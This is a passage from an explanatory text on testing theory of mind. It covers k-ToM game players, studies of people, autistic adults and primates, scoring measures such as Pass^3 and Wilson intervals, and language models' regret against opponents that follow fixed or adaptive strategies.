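$$\pi_{\kappa,t}=\frac{\pi_{\kappa,t-1}\,P(a_t\mid\kappa)}{\sum_{\kappa'}\pi_{\kappa',t-1}\,P(a_t\mid\kappa')}$$

Suppose the two levels start out equally likely, and she looks left with probability 0.8 under the 0-ToM model and 0.3 under the 1-ToM model. If she looks left, the probability that she is 0-ToM rises to 0.8/1.1, or about 0.73. 2-ToM's next forecast is the average of the two models' forecasts, weighted by the updated probabilities of the two levels. 2-ToM also adjusts each model's parameters in proportion to how likely that model is.

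Higher levels repeat the construction, with 3-ToM considering three kinds of seeker and so on. A player at any level has only two free parameters of its own, volatility and temperature.

Two free packages implement these players. The MATLAB toolbox VBA covers games with two players and two actions. The Python package tomsup, which Peter Waade and colleagues introduced in 2022, also includes simpler players. Researchers can use tomsup to run simulations or to choose an opponent's moves during an experiment.

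### A few rounds by hand

A simplified version, where each hider only counts moves and always takes the better option, makes the differences between the levels easier to see. For five rounds, the hiding places come from a fixed list, so all three hiders have the same history. The last three columns show where each would hide next.

| Round | Seeker looked | Hiding place | 0-ToM next | 1-ToM next | 2-ToM next |
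|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | left | right | right | either |
| 2 | right | left | either | right | right |
| 3 | right | left | left | right | right |
| 4 | left | right | either | right | right |
| 5 | left | left | right | right | left |

0-ToM counts how often the seeker has looked on each side. After round 3 she has looked right twice and left once, so it hides on the left. 1-ToM counts how often each side has been the hiding place. All three hiding places have been on the left, so it predicts that she will look there next and hides on the right.

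After round 5, 0-ToM and 1-ToM would both hide on the right, but 2-ToM hides on the left. If the seeker is 0-ToM, she will look left, where the hider has hidden in four of the five rounds. If she is 1-ToM, she assumes the hider is 0-ToM and expects the hider to choose the right because she has looked left more often, so she will look right. 2-ToM checks which model has predicted her better. The 0-ToM model was right in rounds 4 and 5 and wrong in rounds 2 and 3. The 1-ToM model was right in rounds 2 and 4, the only rounds in which it made a prediction, because before the others she had looked left and right equally often. 2-ToM concludes that she is probably 1-ToM and hides on the left.

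### Does the deeper player always win?

Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau simulated games between players from 0-ToM to 4-ToM in *Theory of Mind: Did Evolution Fool Us?* (2014), running each pairing 500 times. After 512 rounds of hide-and-seek, the deeper player was ahead in every pairing. 0-ToM was almost always wrong about what 1-ToM would do next. However, the deeper player's lead shrank as the gap between levels grew, because a player that considers many kinds of opponent is less certain which one it faces.

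The result depends on the game. In a coordination game called "battle of the sexes", where both players do best by matching their choices, the shallower player was at no disadvantage, and players gained nothing by going beyond 2-ToM. A competitive game is therefore better for a tester who wants scores to reflect depth of reasoning.

Even in competition, a player can exploit an opponent without modeling its beliefs. In the counting version, a seeker who alternates between left and right wins three rounds in four against 0-ToM. After an odd number of looks, 0-ToM hides on the side where she has looked less often, and she wins because she looks there next. After an even number, the counts are tied and she wins half the time. Winning against 0-ToM is therefore weak evidence of first-order reasoning unless the tester also examines how the player won.

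### Fictitious play, influence play and level-k

k-ToM has several older relatives. In *fictitious play*, which George Brown described in 1951, a player counts all of the opponent's past moves equally and makes the best response to those frequencies. This is what 0-ToM does when its volatility is zero.

*Influence play*, which Hampton, Bossaerts and O'Doherty introduced in 2008, lies between 0-ToM and 1-ToM. An influence player tracks the opponent's moves but also allows for the effect of its own last move. Suppose that a seeker estimates the probability $p_t$ that the hider will choose left. Let $h_t$ be 1 if the hider did choose left, and $b_t$ be 1 if she looked left. Her next estimate is

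$$p_{t+1}=p_t+\eta\,(h_t-p_t)-2w\,p_t(1-p_t)(b_t-q_t),$$

where $q_t$ is how strongly the hider seems to have expected her to look left, which she works out backwards from $p_t$ using the softmax rule. The first correction, with weight $\eta$, is ordinary frequency learning. The second, with weight $w$, allows for the hider's surprise. If she looked left when the hider didn't expect it, the hider will now expect it more, and so is less likely to choose left. She doesn't keep a belief about how the hider learns, or consider that the hider might be modelling her. In simulations, influence players beat 0-ToM and lose to 1-ToM.

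Economists use *level-k* players to explain how people play a game once, with no history to learn from. In a guessing game that Rosemarie Nagel studied in 1995, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. Level-0 players pick at random and average 50. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is level 0 and picks 33, and a level-2 player assumes everyone else is level 1 and picks 22. In the *cognitive hierarchy* model of Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), a player assumes the other players are a mixture of all the lower levels.

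2-ToM also considers a mixture of lower levels, but it learns the proportions from the opponent's moves, whereas level-k and cognitive-hierarchy players start with fixed assumptions. Level-k also needs a biased level-0 player. If a level-0 hider tosses a coin, a level-1 seeker has no reason to prefer either side, and neither do players at higher levels.

### Control opponents

An agent may lose to a 1-ToM opponent because it failed to model that opponent, misunderstood the rules, or stopped paying attention. Testers include simpler opponents to distinguish between these explanations.

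A *biased random* hider follows a prepared random sequence that chooses one side more often, usually 65 per cent of the time. It ignores the seeker, so modelling its beliefs gives no advantage. An agent that can't beat it has a more basic problem than a lack of theory of mind. If people's scores against it are the same under two sets of instructions, while their scores against 1-ToM differ, a general change in effort is unlikely to explain the difference.

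A *Q-learning* hider learns the value of each hiding place from its own wins and losses. When it uses a place and gets reward $R$, it updates that place's value $V$ to $V+\alpha(R-V)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The hider adapts to the seeker without representing anything about her. An agent that beats this hider but loses to 1-ToM can at least cope with an opponent that changes.

A *win-stay/lose-shift* hider returns to the same place after a win and switches after a loss. With two hiding places, it always hides on the side opposite the seeker's last look. If she looked left, for example, the hider either won on the right and stays there, or lost on the left and moves to the right. A seeker who alternates sides will therefore beat it in every round after the first. An agent that beats this hider and 0-ToM, but not 1-ToM, may have learned only to alternate.

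In the three studies of people and animals below, only the biased random player served as a control opponent. The researchers used reinforcement learning (the same rule as Q-learning) and win-stay/lose-shift as possible descriptions of how the participants themselves played.

### Hide-and-seek or slot machines

Devaine and colleagues presented the same game to participants as either hide-and-seek or slot machines. Each game lasted 60 rounds, with 1.3 seconds to choose in each. Participants played four games under each description, against a biased random player, 0-ToM, 1-ToM and 2-ToM. The laboratory did not allow deceptive instructions, so the researchers told participants that they would play "against four different players" and seated them in a room with others doing the same. The researchers excluded three of the 29 participants from the analysis because they did very badly on a memory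 task.

The researchers scored each game as correct choices minus incorrect ones. Participants averaged +1.79 in hide-and-seek and −1.28 at the slot machines. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.002) but small, about 30.9 correct choices out of 60 compared with 29.4. It was largest against 1-ToM and absent against the biased random player. Even in hide-and-seek, participants only broke even with 2-ToM.

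Afterwards, most participants said they had tried to adapt to their opponent in hide-and-seek and had looked for patterns over time in the slot machines. Their choices matched these accounts. In hide-and-seek, 2-ToM best fit the choices of an estimated 59 per cent of people, and 1-ToM those of 26 per cent. For the slot machines, models without mentalizing fit better.

There are two reasons for caution. First, participants always played hide-and-seek before the slot machines, so they may have been tired by the second game. The researchers reply that practice should have helped them there. Second, scores in the games were not significantly related to seven other measures, including a false-belief task and a test of nested beliefs in stories. The researchers take this as evidence that general abilities such as memory don't explain success. But if the games and the stories both measure theory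 of mind, we would expect their scores to be related. A sample of 26 people is too small to rule out a modest relation.

Forgeot d'Arc, Devaine and Daunizeau (2020), in *Social behavioural adaptation in Autism*, ran the experiment with 24 autistic and 24 neurotypical adults matched for age, sex and IQ. This time the 16 games came in a pseudo-random order. The neurotypical adults again did better against 1-ToM and 2-ToM when they thought they were playing a person, so fatigue is unlikely to explain the earlier result.

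The autistic adults played the same way under both descriptions. They lost to 1-ToM and 2-ToM but beat 0-ToM, while the neurotypical adults only broke even against it. Influence play was the best model for most of the autistic adults, and it explains this pattern well, since influence players beat 0-ToM and lose to anything deeper. Raising the stakes from one cent to ten dollars a game made no difference to either group, which counts against the idea that the autistic adults weren't motivated.

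The researchers also tried to predict which group each person belonged to. Using scores alone, they classified 73 per cent of people correctly, and adding measures from the fitted models raised this to 79 per cent. They regard this as a proof of concept, not a diagnostic test.

### Primates playing their caregivers

In *Reading wild minds*, by Devaine, San-Galli and colleagues (2017), 39 animals from seven primate species played hide-and-seek for food. A familiar caregiver held out two closed fists, one containing a piece of fruit, and the animal chose by pointing to one or touching it. The caregiver hid the fruit in the hand selected by a computer, which ran the biased random player, 0-ToM or 1-ToM. If the animal chose wrongly, the caregiver pretended to eat the fruit with obvious pleasure. Each animal was meant to play twelve daily sessions of 60 trials.

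On average, the animals beat the biased random player and lost to both 0-ToM and 1-ToM. Species with larger brains did worse overall, which the researchers traced to a misunderstanding. The caregivers fed these animals every day, and some seem to have played as if the caregiver were trying to help them. An animal that expects help should keep choosing the same hand so that the caregiver knows where to put the fruit, but an opponent trying to win can easily exploit this. The experimenters had controlled the confederate's strategy but not the animals' beliefs about the confederate's goal.

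The researchers then fitted ten models to the choices. Among the apes, the most common best fit was a cooperative version of influence play, at an estimated 50 per cent. Among the monkeys and lemurs, reinforcement learning (33 per cent) and win-stay/lose-shift (28 per cent) were most common. The average probability that an animal's play was "compatible" with theory of mind ranged from 0.25 in mangabeys to 0.81 in chimpanzees. Across species, this probability correlated with brain volume (r = 0.75) but not significantly with group size.

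These figures depend on counting influence play as a form of theory of mind. The researchers call influence play a precursor to theory of mind, and they found no strong evidence that any of the animals played like 1-ToM or 2-ToM.

### Opponents of known depth in other games

When there are only two possible moves, each one reveals little about the reasoning behind it. Veltman, de Weerd and Verbrugge, in *Training the use of theory of mind using artificial agents*, used the Mod game, a larger relative of rock-paper-scissors. Two players each pick a number from 1 to 24, arranged in a circle, and a player scores by picking the number exactly one above the other's. (1 counts as one above 24.)

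Sixteen students played against first-, second- and third-order agents, and against one that chose its order at random in every round. These agents are simpler than k-ToM. They assume that the other player learns as fast as they do, and they switch to lower-order reasoning when their higher-order predictions fail. The students knew their opponent's order, except when they played the randomizing agent.

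| Opponent | Student's median wins in 20 rounds | Agent's median wins |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | 16 | 0 |
| Second-order | 5 | 3 |
| Third-order | 3 | 2 |
| Random order | 1 | 1 |

Random play would win less than one round in 20 on average, so the students did well against the first three agents, though much less well against the two deeper ones. The paper reports that the students used up to fourth-order theory of mind, based on estimates that third- and fourth-order strategies each accounted for a little over a fifth of those facing the third-order agent. An even split among the eight candidate strategies would have given each an eighth.

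In *What do you think I think you think?*, Trey Hedden and Jun Zhang (2002) used a game played on a grid of cells. Two players take turns deciding whether to stay in the current cell or move to the next, where both players' payoffs change. Their "myopic" opponent compares only its own payoffs in the current and next cells. Their "predictive" opponent also considers what the participant will do after it moves. Before choosing, participants predicted the opponent's decision. Most began by expecting a myopic opponent, and those who faced a predictive one adjusted only gradually.

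Wako Yoshida and colleagues (2010) used the stag hunt, a cooperative game in which two hunters can catch a stag together for a large reward, or either can catch a rabbit alone for a small one. A hunter who goes after the stag has to trust the other to do the same. The researchers varied how deeply the computer-controlled partner reasoned, and participants had to infer its sophistication from its moves. Depth is therefore useful in this game for judging whether to rely on a partner, whereas in hide-and-seek it only helps a player win.

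### Estimating a player's own order

Different ways of playing can produce the same score, so researchers estimate a player's order by comparing its moves with the predictions of several models. In each round, each model uses the history so far to assign a probability to the player's next move. Multiplying these probabilities over all rounds gives the likelihood of the whole sequence. Researchers average this likelihood over plausible parameter settings to get the *model evidence*, which favours a more flexible model only if the flexibility improves its predictions enough.

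Small differences in probability add up quickly. If one model gives the player's actual moves a typical probability of 0.60 and another gives them 0.55, the first is about 185 times better supported after 60 rounds, since $(0.60/0.55)^{60}\approx185$. But 0.60 is not far above the 0.50 of a coin toss, so the first model may still describe the player poorly even though it is better than the second.

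When researchers study a group, they usually assume that its members may follow different models, and they estimate how common each model is. The percentages for 1-ToM and 2-ToM in people, and for influence play in apes, are such estimates.

The model that best fits a player's choices may not be the process the player uses. *Strategic Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors*, a chapter in an online modelling textbook, warns that win-stay/lose-shift and 0-ToM can produce superficially similar choices. In two-place hide-and-seek the choices can be identical, because a win-stay/lose-shift hider always avoids the side where the seeker last looked, and so does a 0-ToM hider that gives all its weight to the last round. Devaine and colleagues also found that their 2014 method could confuse win-stay/lose-shift with a player that learns sequences of two or three moves.

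The way a player represents the game can also change its apparent order. The students in the Mod game saw the numbers in a circle and may have thought about how far the opponent moved each time. Veltman and colleagues point out that a zeroth-order player who tracks these jumps behaves much like a first-order player who tracks the numbers. Some of the high orders in their results may therefore come from lower-order reasoning about jumps.

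Another limit is that some of a player's settings are hard to estimate from game data. *Reading Other Minds*, from the same textbook, simulates 150-round games with a simplified 1-ToM, then tries to recover the settings that produced them. It recovers how randomly the player chooses, but does poorly at recovering the player's assumptions about its opponent, which are what make 1-ToM a model of another mind.

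The chapter also re-analyses the primates' games against 0-ToM, comparing only 0-ToM and 1-ToM as models of the animals. It finds no clear relation between brain volume and 1-ToM play. The estimated effect is slightly negative, with a 90 per cent interval that extends well to either side of zero. The re-analysis shows how much the conclusion depends on which models the researchers include, but it doesn't refute the original finding, because it leaves out influence play, the model that fitted the apes best.

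Researchers can check in advance whether they can tell their models apart. In a *confusion analysis*, which the documentation for VBA recommends, they simulate players of every type in the planned game, fit all the models to each simulated player, and count how often they identify the right model. If they often confuse two models, they can change the game. In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi chose payoffs that distinguish between players who learn from their own rewards and players who learn what the opponent will do.

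## How are success rates computed and compared?

The same answers can give different success rates, depending on what the tester counts as a pass. Suppose an agent answers five questions about a scene and has an independent 90 per cent chance of getting each one right. Its success rate is 90 per cent if each answer counts as a separate trial, but $0.9^5$, or 59 per cent, if it has to answer all five correctly to pass the scene.

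### One answer, a whole scene or a completed task

Slater and colleagues use the strict rule for their belief-inducing tasks. A model passes only if every belief and fact in the goal holds at the same time. In the question-and-answer version of each task, the model must answer every question correctly, so the two versions have comparable rules.

*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) asks five questions about each story, from zeroth to fourth order. Its "joint accuracy" counts an answer as correct only if the model also answered every lower-order question about that story correctly. In June 2023, GPT-4's joint accuracy was nearly perfect at zeroth order and nearly zero at fourth. The scoring rule accounts for part of such a decline, since a model that got 90 per cent of the questions right at every order, independently, would have joint accuracies of 90, 81, 73, 66 and 59 per cent. GPT-4's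 ordinary accuracy also fell steeply, so the rule doesn't explain the whole decline.

A model may answer every question correctly and still make a mistake that the questions don't reveal. In an example from *OmniToM* (2026), one character moves a shirt while another is away. Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered all five questions about the shirt, including a second-order one, but its separate list of the characters' beliefs contained an error about who had access to information about the move.

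When passing means completing a task, the tester has to decide whether the agents must also hold the right beliefs. In EnactToM, the household test from Juneja and colleagues, a team completes a task once the physical conditions hold, such as the bowl being on the table. At the end, the agents answer a separate question about whether the right teammate knows this. A team can therefore complete a task without everyone knowing what the goal requires them to know.

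Some testers give partial credit. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023), which compares models with children, gives one point for a correct answer to most kinds of story and up to two more for the explanation, as agreed by two expert raters. A correct answer with an irrelevant explanation therefore earns a third of the points.

Formatting and missing runs can also affect the score. *Jev-ToM* (2026) requires a valid output as well as the correct choice, so a model can lose marks for probabilities that don't sum to one. Juneja and colleagues count missing runs as failures, which may have lowered the scores of three of their seven models.

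A tester who combines several benchmarks must also choose how to weight them. If a model gets 90 per cent on a benchmark with 1,000 questions and 50 per cent on one with 100, its pooled accuracy is 86 per cent, but the average of its two scores is 70 per cent. *Jev-ToM* averages the benchmark scores to get its overall score, so that the larger benchmarks don't dominate.

### Average, Pass@3 and Pass^3

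Language models often give different answers when they repeat a task, so testers run each task several times. With three runs, the *average pass rate* is the share of all runs that succeed. *Pass@3* is the share of tasks that succeed in at least one run, and *Pass^3* is the share that succeed in all three. If every run succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{Pass@}3=1-(1-p)^3,\qquad \text{Pass}^{\wedge}3=p^3.$$

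| Measure | Question it answers | Agent with $p=0.8$ | Guesser among three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | How often does one attempt succeed? | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Pass@3 | Can the agent succeed if it gets three tries? | 0.992 | 0.70 |
| Pass^3 | Does the agent succeed every time? | 0.512 | 0.04 |

Pass@3 makes sense for a programmer who can test three versions of some code and keep the one that works. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced Pass^k for jobs such as customer service, where an agent has to be consistent. Pass^3 is usually better for theory-of-mind tests as well, because an agent that guesses among three boxes has a 70 per cent chance of being right at least once in three runs.

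If the tester has more than three runs of a task, *τ-bench* gives an unbiased estimate of Pass^3, $\binom{c}{3}/\binom{n}{3}$, where $c$ is the number of successes in $n$ runs. Four successes in five runs give 4/10, or 0.4. Cubing the observed success rate of 0.8 would give 0.512, but this overestimates Pass^3 on average.

It is also wrong to calculate Pass@3 or Pass^3 from the average success rate over a whole benchmark, unless all the tasks are equally difficult. If an agent always passes eight tasks out of ten and always fails the other two, its average success rate, Pass@3 and Pass^3 are all 0.8.

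In Juneja and colleagues' results, for example, Gemini-Flash averaged 42.5 per cent on the standard tasks, with a Pass@3 of 70.0 and a Pass^3 of 22.5. If every task had been equally difficult, the same average would have given a Pass@3 of 81 and a Pass^3 of 8. The percentages correspond to 40 tasks with three runs each, so we can work out how many tasks the model completed zero, one, two or three times.

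| Successful runs out of three | Tasks observed | Tasks expected if equally difficult |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 14 | 16.9 |
| 2 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 3.1 |

Gemini-Flash was reliable on some tasks and did very poorly on others. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that when runs share some condition that affects success, Pass^k is at least as high as the average success rate raised to the power $k$, and recommends using the gap between the two as a diagnostic. The shared condition may be task difficulty or something like a prompt template, so a large gap is a reason to inspect the runs.

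The choice of measure can change whether one model looks better than another. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, compared a model before and after further training on simulated business tasks. The trained version averaged 4 to 15 percentage points higher in all five business settings. The difference was no longer statistically significant on Pass@5 and had almost vanished on Pass@20. The training seems mainly to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

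### Is 12 out of 20 better than guessing?

Suppose an agent answers the second-order question in 20 different three-box stories and gets 12 right. Someone guessing would expect to get 6.7 right. The probability that a guesser does at least as well as the agent is

$$\sum_{k=12}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\left(\tfrac13\right)^k\left(\tfrac23\right)^{20-k}\approx 0.013,$$

so guessing is an unlikely explanation. Eleven correct would also have been enough at the usual 5 per cent threshold, but ten would not. A tester who tries many agents needs a stricter threshold, because if ten agents all guess, there is a 32 per cent chance that at least one of them gets 11 or more.

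The test doesn't tell us how good the agent is. For that we can use the *Wilson interval*, a range of underlying success rates that are compatible with the result. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials, it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z=1.96$ for 95 per cent confidence. For 12 out of 20 it runs from 39 to 78 per cent. That excludes one third, but includes both an agent that usually fails and one that is right more than three-quarters of the time. With 60 out of 100, the interval narrows to between 50 and 69 per cent.

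The chance level depends on what counts as a pass. In *Epistemology for Beginners*, a study of how young children understand falsity, 12 of 26 four-year-olds got all four first- and second-order tasks right. The researchers tested this against a 1 in 16 chance of guessing all four correctly, which would produce only one or two perfect scores.

### Sorting the wrong answers

In the three-box story, zeroth-order reasoning leads to box C, first-order to B and second-order to A. Because the answers differ, the tester can ask which order best explains all of an agent's choices, including the wrong ones.

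Each of three hypothetical players, one for each order, chooses the box for its own order with probability 0.9 and each of the other two by mistake with probability 0.05. As when fitting models to moves in a game, the tester multiplies these probabilities to get the likelihood of an agent's choices. If an agent chooses A 12 times, B six times and C twice, the likelihood of its choices under the second-order player is $0.9^{12}\times0.05^{8}$. The table gives the natural logarithms of the likelihoods, and the player whose number is closest to zero fits best.

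| Player | Agent 1: 12 A, 6 B, 2 C | Agent 2: 3 A, 16 B, 1 C |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroth-order | −54.1 | −57.0 |
| First-order | −42.6 | −13.7 |
| Second-order | −25.2 | −51.2 |
| Guesses among the boxes | −22.0 | −22.0 |

Agent 2 got only three answers right, but it wasn't guessing. A first-order player would be about 4,000 times more likely than a guesser to make the choices it made.

Agent 1 gave 12 correct answers. The second-order player fits its answers far better than the other two orders do, and 34 million times better than the first-order player. But a guesser fits them 26 times better still, because eight mistakes are too many for a player who slips 10 per cent of the time. The chance test has already made pure guessing unlikely, so Agent 1 probably mixes strategies or slips much more often. A tester who compared only the three orders would have confidently called it a second-order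 reasoner.

Even if a test has no separate box for each order, a tester can check whether an agent gives lower-order answers too often by comparing how often its answers match across orders with how often the correct answers do. He et al. found that GPT-4's second-, third- and fourth-order answers matched its own first-order answer 72, 65 and 60 per cent of the time, while the correct answers matched 31, 21 and 22 per cent of the time.

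Some errors don't correspond to any order of theory of mind. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) sorted wrong answers by the location they named. Of the models in its error analysis, o3-mini did best on first-order questions but worst on second-order ones. It made one error, which the paper calls "First Common Location", far more often than the other models did.

### Comparing one order with another

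Second-order stories are often longer than first-order ones, with more events and people to remember, so an agent may do worse on second-order questions for reasons other than the extra belief. Hu and colleagues recommend that testers list such demands and include control conditions to see whether models can handle them.

The simplest way to match the orders is to ask all the questions about the same story, as He and colleagues do. Every order then has the same number of events, although the higher-order questions are still longer. The stories have one to three chapters, so the tester can also vary length and order independently. Arslan and colleagues reduced the memory load for children by keeping the pictures visible throughout the story. In the three-location stories, the children got 95 per cent of the control questions right, 81 per cent of the first-order questions and 17 per cent of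 the second-order questions, so forgetting the plot can't explain most of the difference.

The answer's position in the story should match too. GPT-4 did better in *HI-TOM*'s long stories when the answer was the first or last container mentioned. In HOPTOM, whose questions have a verified effective order, the deepest belief depends on one of the earliest events. You et al. suggest this may be why GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly better at fifth order than at fourth, since a model that names an early location may be right by accident.

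An agent could fail an EnactToM task because it can't open a cabinet, so Juneja and colleagues first run each task with everyone's private information revealed to the whole team, and reject it if the agents still fail. Without this check, 51 per cent of the generated tasks were physically impossible.

Once the orders are matched, the tester can check whether passes form a *scale*, in which every second-order pass comes with a first-order pass. Suppose an agent passes the first-order question in 80 of 100 stories and the second-order question in 40. If the two were unrelated, we would expect it to fail the first-order question but pass the second-order one in 8 stories (20 per cent of 40). If this happens in only 2, the results are close to a scale. Loevinger's coefficient is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected violations, which here is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. It is 1 for a perfect scale and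 0 when the orders are unrelated.

This test needs the answers for each story and enough second-order passes. At Arslan and colleagues' rates of 81 per cent for first-order questions and 17 per cent for second-order ones, only about 3 per cent of cases would be violations (a second-order pass with a first-order failure), even if the two abilities were independent.

Joint accuracy assumes that the orders form a scale, so it counts a pass at a higher order as a failure unless the lower orders were passed too. The people who took HOPTOM don't fit this assumption, because they gave 35 correct answers out of 60 at third order and 19 at second. In at least 16 cases, then, someone passed at third order and failed at second on the same story. Some of these passes may have been lucky, but joint accuracy would have counted them all as failures.

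### Does the score hold in other settings?

An agent that scores 80 per cent in each of five settings has the same mean as one that scores 100 per cent in four and zero in the fifth. The second agent's success depends on something about the setting, and its mean does not predict how it will do in the fifth.

Slater and colleagues set the same 120 goals in a government building, a hospital, a hotel, a military base and a wedding reception, and report that the models were more sensitive to context than people were. On false-belief goals, GPT-5's success rate had a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points across the five settings, compared with 2 for people. But with only 88 such goals per setting, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 4 points for GPT-5 and 5 for people. The evidence is better for true-belief goals, where GPT-5's standard deviation was 10 points and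 chance would explain at most 6. Across all the models, tasks at the hotel were somewhat easier than tasks in the government building, and tasks at the wedding were harder.

Tests can also change the wording by degrees. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* used the original stories, versions with different names and objects, and completely new stories about the same kind of mental state. A model that does well only on the originals may have memorised them.

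It is best to compare two settings or prompts on the same tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) counts how many runs succeed on each task in each setting, then applies the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and checks whether the increases outweigh the decreases. The test can detect an improvement from one success in three runs to two, which Pass^3 would miss.

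### Who are the humans in a human baseline?

A claim that a model beats people depends on which people took the test and how. Slater and colleagues recruited 40 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and required fluent English and a good record of completing studies. Participants had up to five attempts at each of two practice tasks, with feedback. The researchers excluded anyone who failed either practice task or both attention checks. They therefore describe their baseline as Prolific participants who could pass a basic version of the task.

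Unlike the human participants, the models did not have to pass practice tasks first. Claude 3.5 Haiku passed none of the false-belief tasks where it had to act, and a person who did that badly would probably have been screened out.

People and models also used different interfaces. The models used text, but people did unexpectedly badly with text in a pilot, so the researchers let them drag pictures of characters and objects between rooms. This is fairer to people if the aim is to measure how well they plan for others' beliefs, but it means that they weren't doing exactly the same thing as GPT-5, the only model to beat them. Each person did 15 tasks once, so the data don't measure how consistent people are on repeated attempts.

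Excluding participants can also lower a baseline. Arslan and colleagues wanted to study wrong answers, so they left out seven children who had answered both second-order questions correctly. Including those children raises the share of correct answers from 17 to about 25 per cent. That is still below the one third expected from guessing, but 17 per cent would be a misleading benchmark for a model.

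Testers shouldn't assume that people would get everything right. Hu and colleagues point to an experiment in which both people and models did worse when researchers altered the standard stories, for example by making a mislabelled bag transparent.

### Repeats and near-copies are not new tasks

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) argues that published scores too often come from a single run, and that papers rarely report how many runs they used. More runs reduce the random variation, which may come from a language-model confederate as well as the tested agent, but they don't add new tasks.

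Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs of each, and the average success rate was 48 per cent. Treating all 400 runs as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct standard error for estimating the agent's success rate on other tasks of the same kind is 7.3 points. More runs of each task would keep shrinking the first figure, but the second would still be limited by having only 20 tasks.

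EnactToM reports an average success rate of 42.5 per cent for Gemini-Flash, with a standard error of 4.5 points. Juneja and colleagues calculated that error as if the 120 attempts were independent, although they covered only 40 tasks. Using the counts for each task, the standard error is about 6.0 points when generalising to similar tasks, and 3.6 points for those 40 tasks alone.

Stories generated from one template can be nearly as repetitive as repeated runs. HOPTOM has 200 questions at each order, but they come from ten plots with 20 texts each. If the results for texts with the same plot have a correlation of $\rho$, the 200 questions are worth only

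$$\frac{200}{1+19\rho}$$

independent ones. GPT-6 Sol got 32.5 per cent right at fourth order, with a standard error of 3.3 points if all 200 questions are independent. If $\rho$ is 0.3, they are worth about 30 questions, and the error is 8.6 points. If the plot completely determines whether the model succeeds, they are worth ten questions, and the error is 15 points. A tester who can afford more stories should therefore write new plots before changing the names in old ones.

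## How do language models play against opponents of known order?

Riemer and colleagues had common open-weight language models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that always played Rock. The models soon predicted Rock, but they kept playing Rock, Paper and Scissors about equally often.

The equilibrium strategy in Rock-Paper-Scissors is to choose each move with equal probability, which even a clever opponent cannot exploit. Against a partner that only plays Rock, this strategy wins a third of the rounds, while always playing Paper would win all of them.

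### The gap between prediction and play

Riemer and colleagues compared literal with functional theory of mind by measuring both as regret per round, a model's shortfall from the best possible play. They calculated each model's actual regret and the regret it would have had if it had always made the best reply to its own prediction. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so a model that wins as often as it loses has a regret of 1.

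| Player, against a partner that repeats one move | Correct predictions | Actual regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 96.2% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

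The learning program in the last row, which only keeps a table of what its moves have earned, did far better than the first four models.

The high prediction scores are less impressive than they look, because Riemer and colleagues took as the prediction whichever move the model gave the highest probability of coming next in the text, and a long record of Rocks is easy to continue. When they asked Mixtral to predict the move, it was right 59.6 per cent of the time. When they also had it reason step by step, it was right 33.5 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. The partner also has no beliefs to model, so the test is zeroth-order. It shows that a model can fail to use its predictions, whatever they are about.

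Llama 3 70B did better, with a regret of 0.44 when it answered directly and 0.21 when it reasoned first. But it still had a regret of 0.24 when the researchers told it the partner's actual next move.

DeepSeek-R1 distilled, a 2025 model trained to reason before answering, reversed the pattern by playing almost perfectly but predicting poorly, which Riemer and colleagues call puzzling. Its near-perfect play didn't carry over to a partner that played tit-for-tat, against which its regret was 0.91, compared with 0.22 for the learning program.

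### An employer that learns what to expect

Sohail and colleagues used opponents that adapt. Between August and October 2025, they collected 2,099 runs of language models and compared them with 251 people. They told the people that they were playing against another person, but everyone played against an algorithm.

The first game, the inspection game, lasted 150 rounds. The tested player was an employee who chose to work or shirk, while an employer chose whether to inspect. The employee earned 50 points by working when the employer inspected or by shirking when it didn't, and otherwise earned nothing. The employer was an influence player, so it learned from the employee's choices and took into account how its own choices affected them.

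Some models played one set of runs with ordinary instructions and another in which they had to predict the employer's choice before making their own. These are the average points per round.

| Player | Ordinary instructions | Prediction first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | – |
| People | about 27 | – |

An employee who tossed a coin would average 25. Three of the four models did much worse than that under ordinary instructions, and people did only about two points better. Neither GPT-5 nor GPT-4.1 with the prediction step differed significantly from people.

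The prediction step helped a great deal, mostly by making the models less predictable. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer only slightly better than chance, DeepSeek no better than chance, and Gemini worse than chance. Without the step, DeepSeek worked in only 1.4 per cent of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 4.8 per cent, so the employer learned to inspect them. With it, they worked in 40 and 47 per cent of rounds. DeepSeek gained seven points a round just by rising from far below chance to chance.

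Sohail and colleagues then fitted several kinds of player to the choices. Influence play fitted people and GPT-5 best. Under ordinary instructions, reinforcement learning fitted DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 best. With the prediction step, the best fit changed to fictitious play for DeepSeek and to influence play for GPT-4.1 and Gemini.

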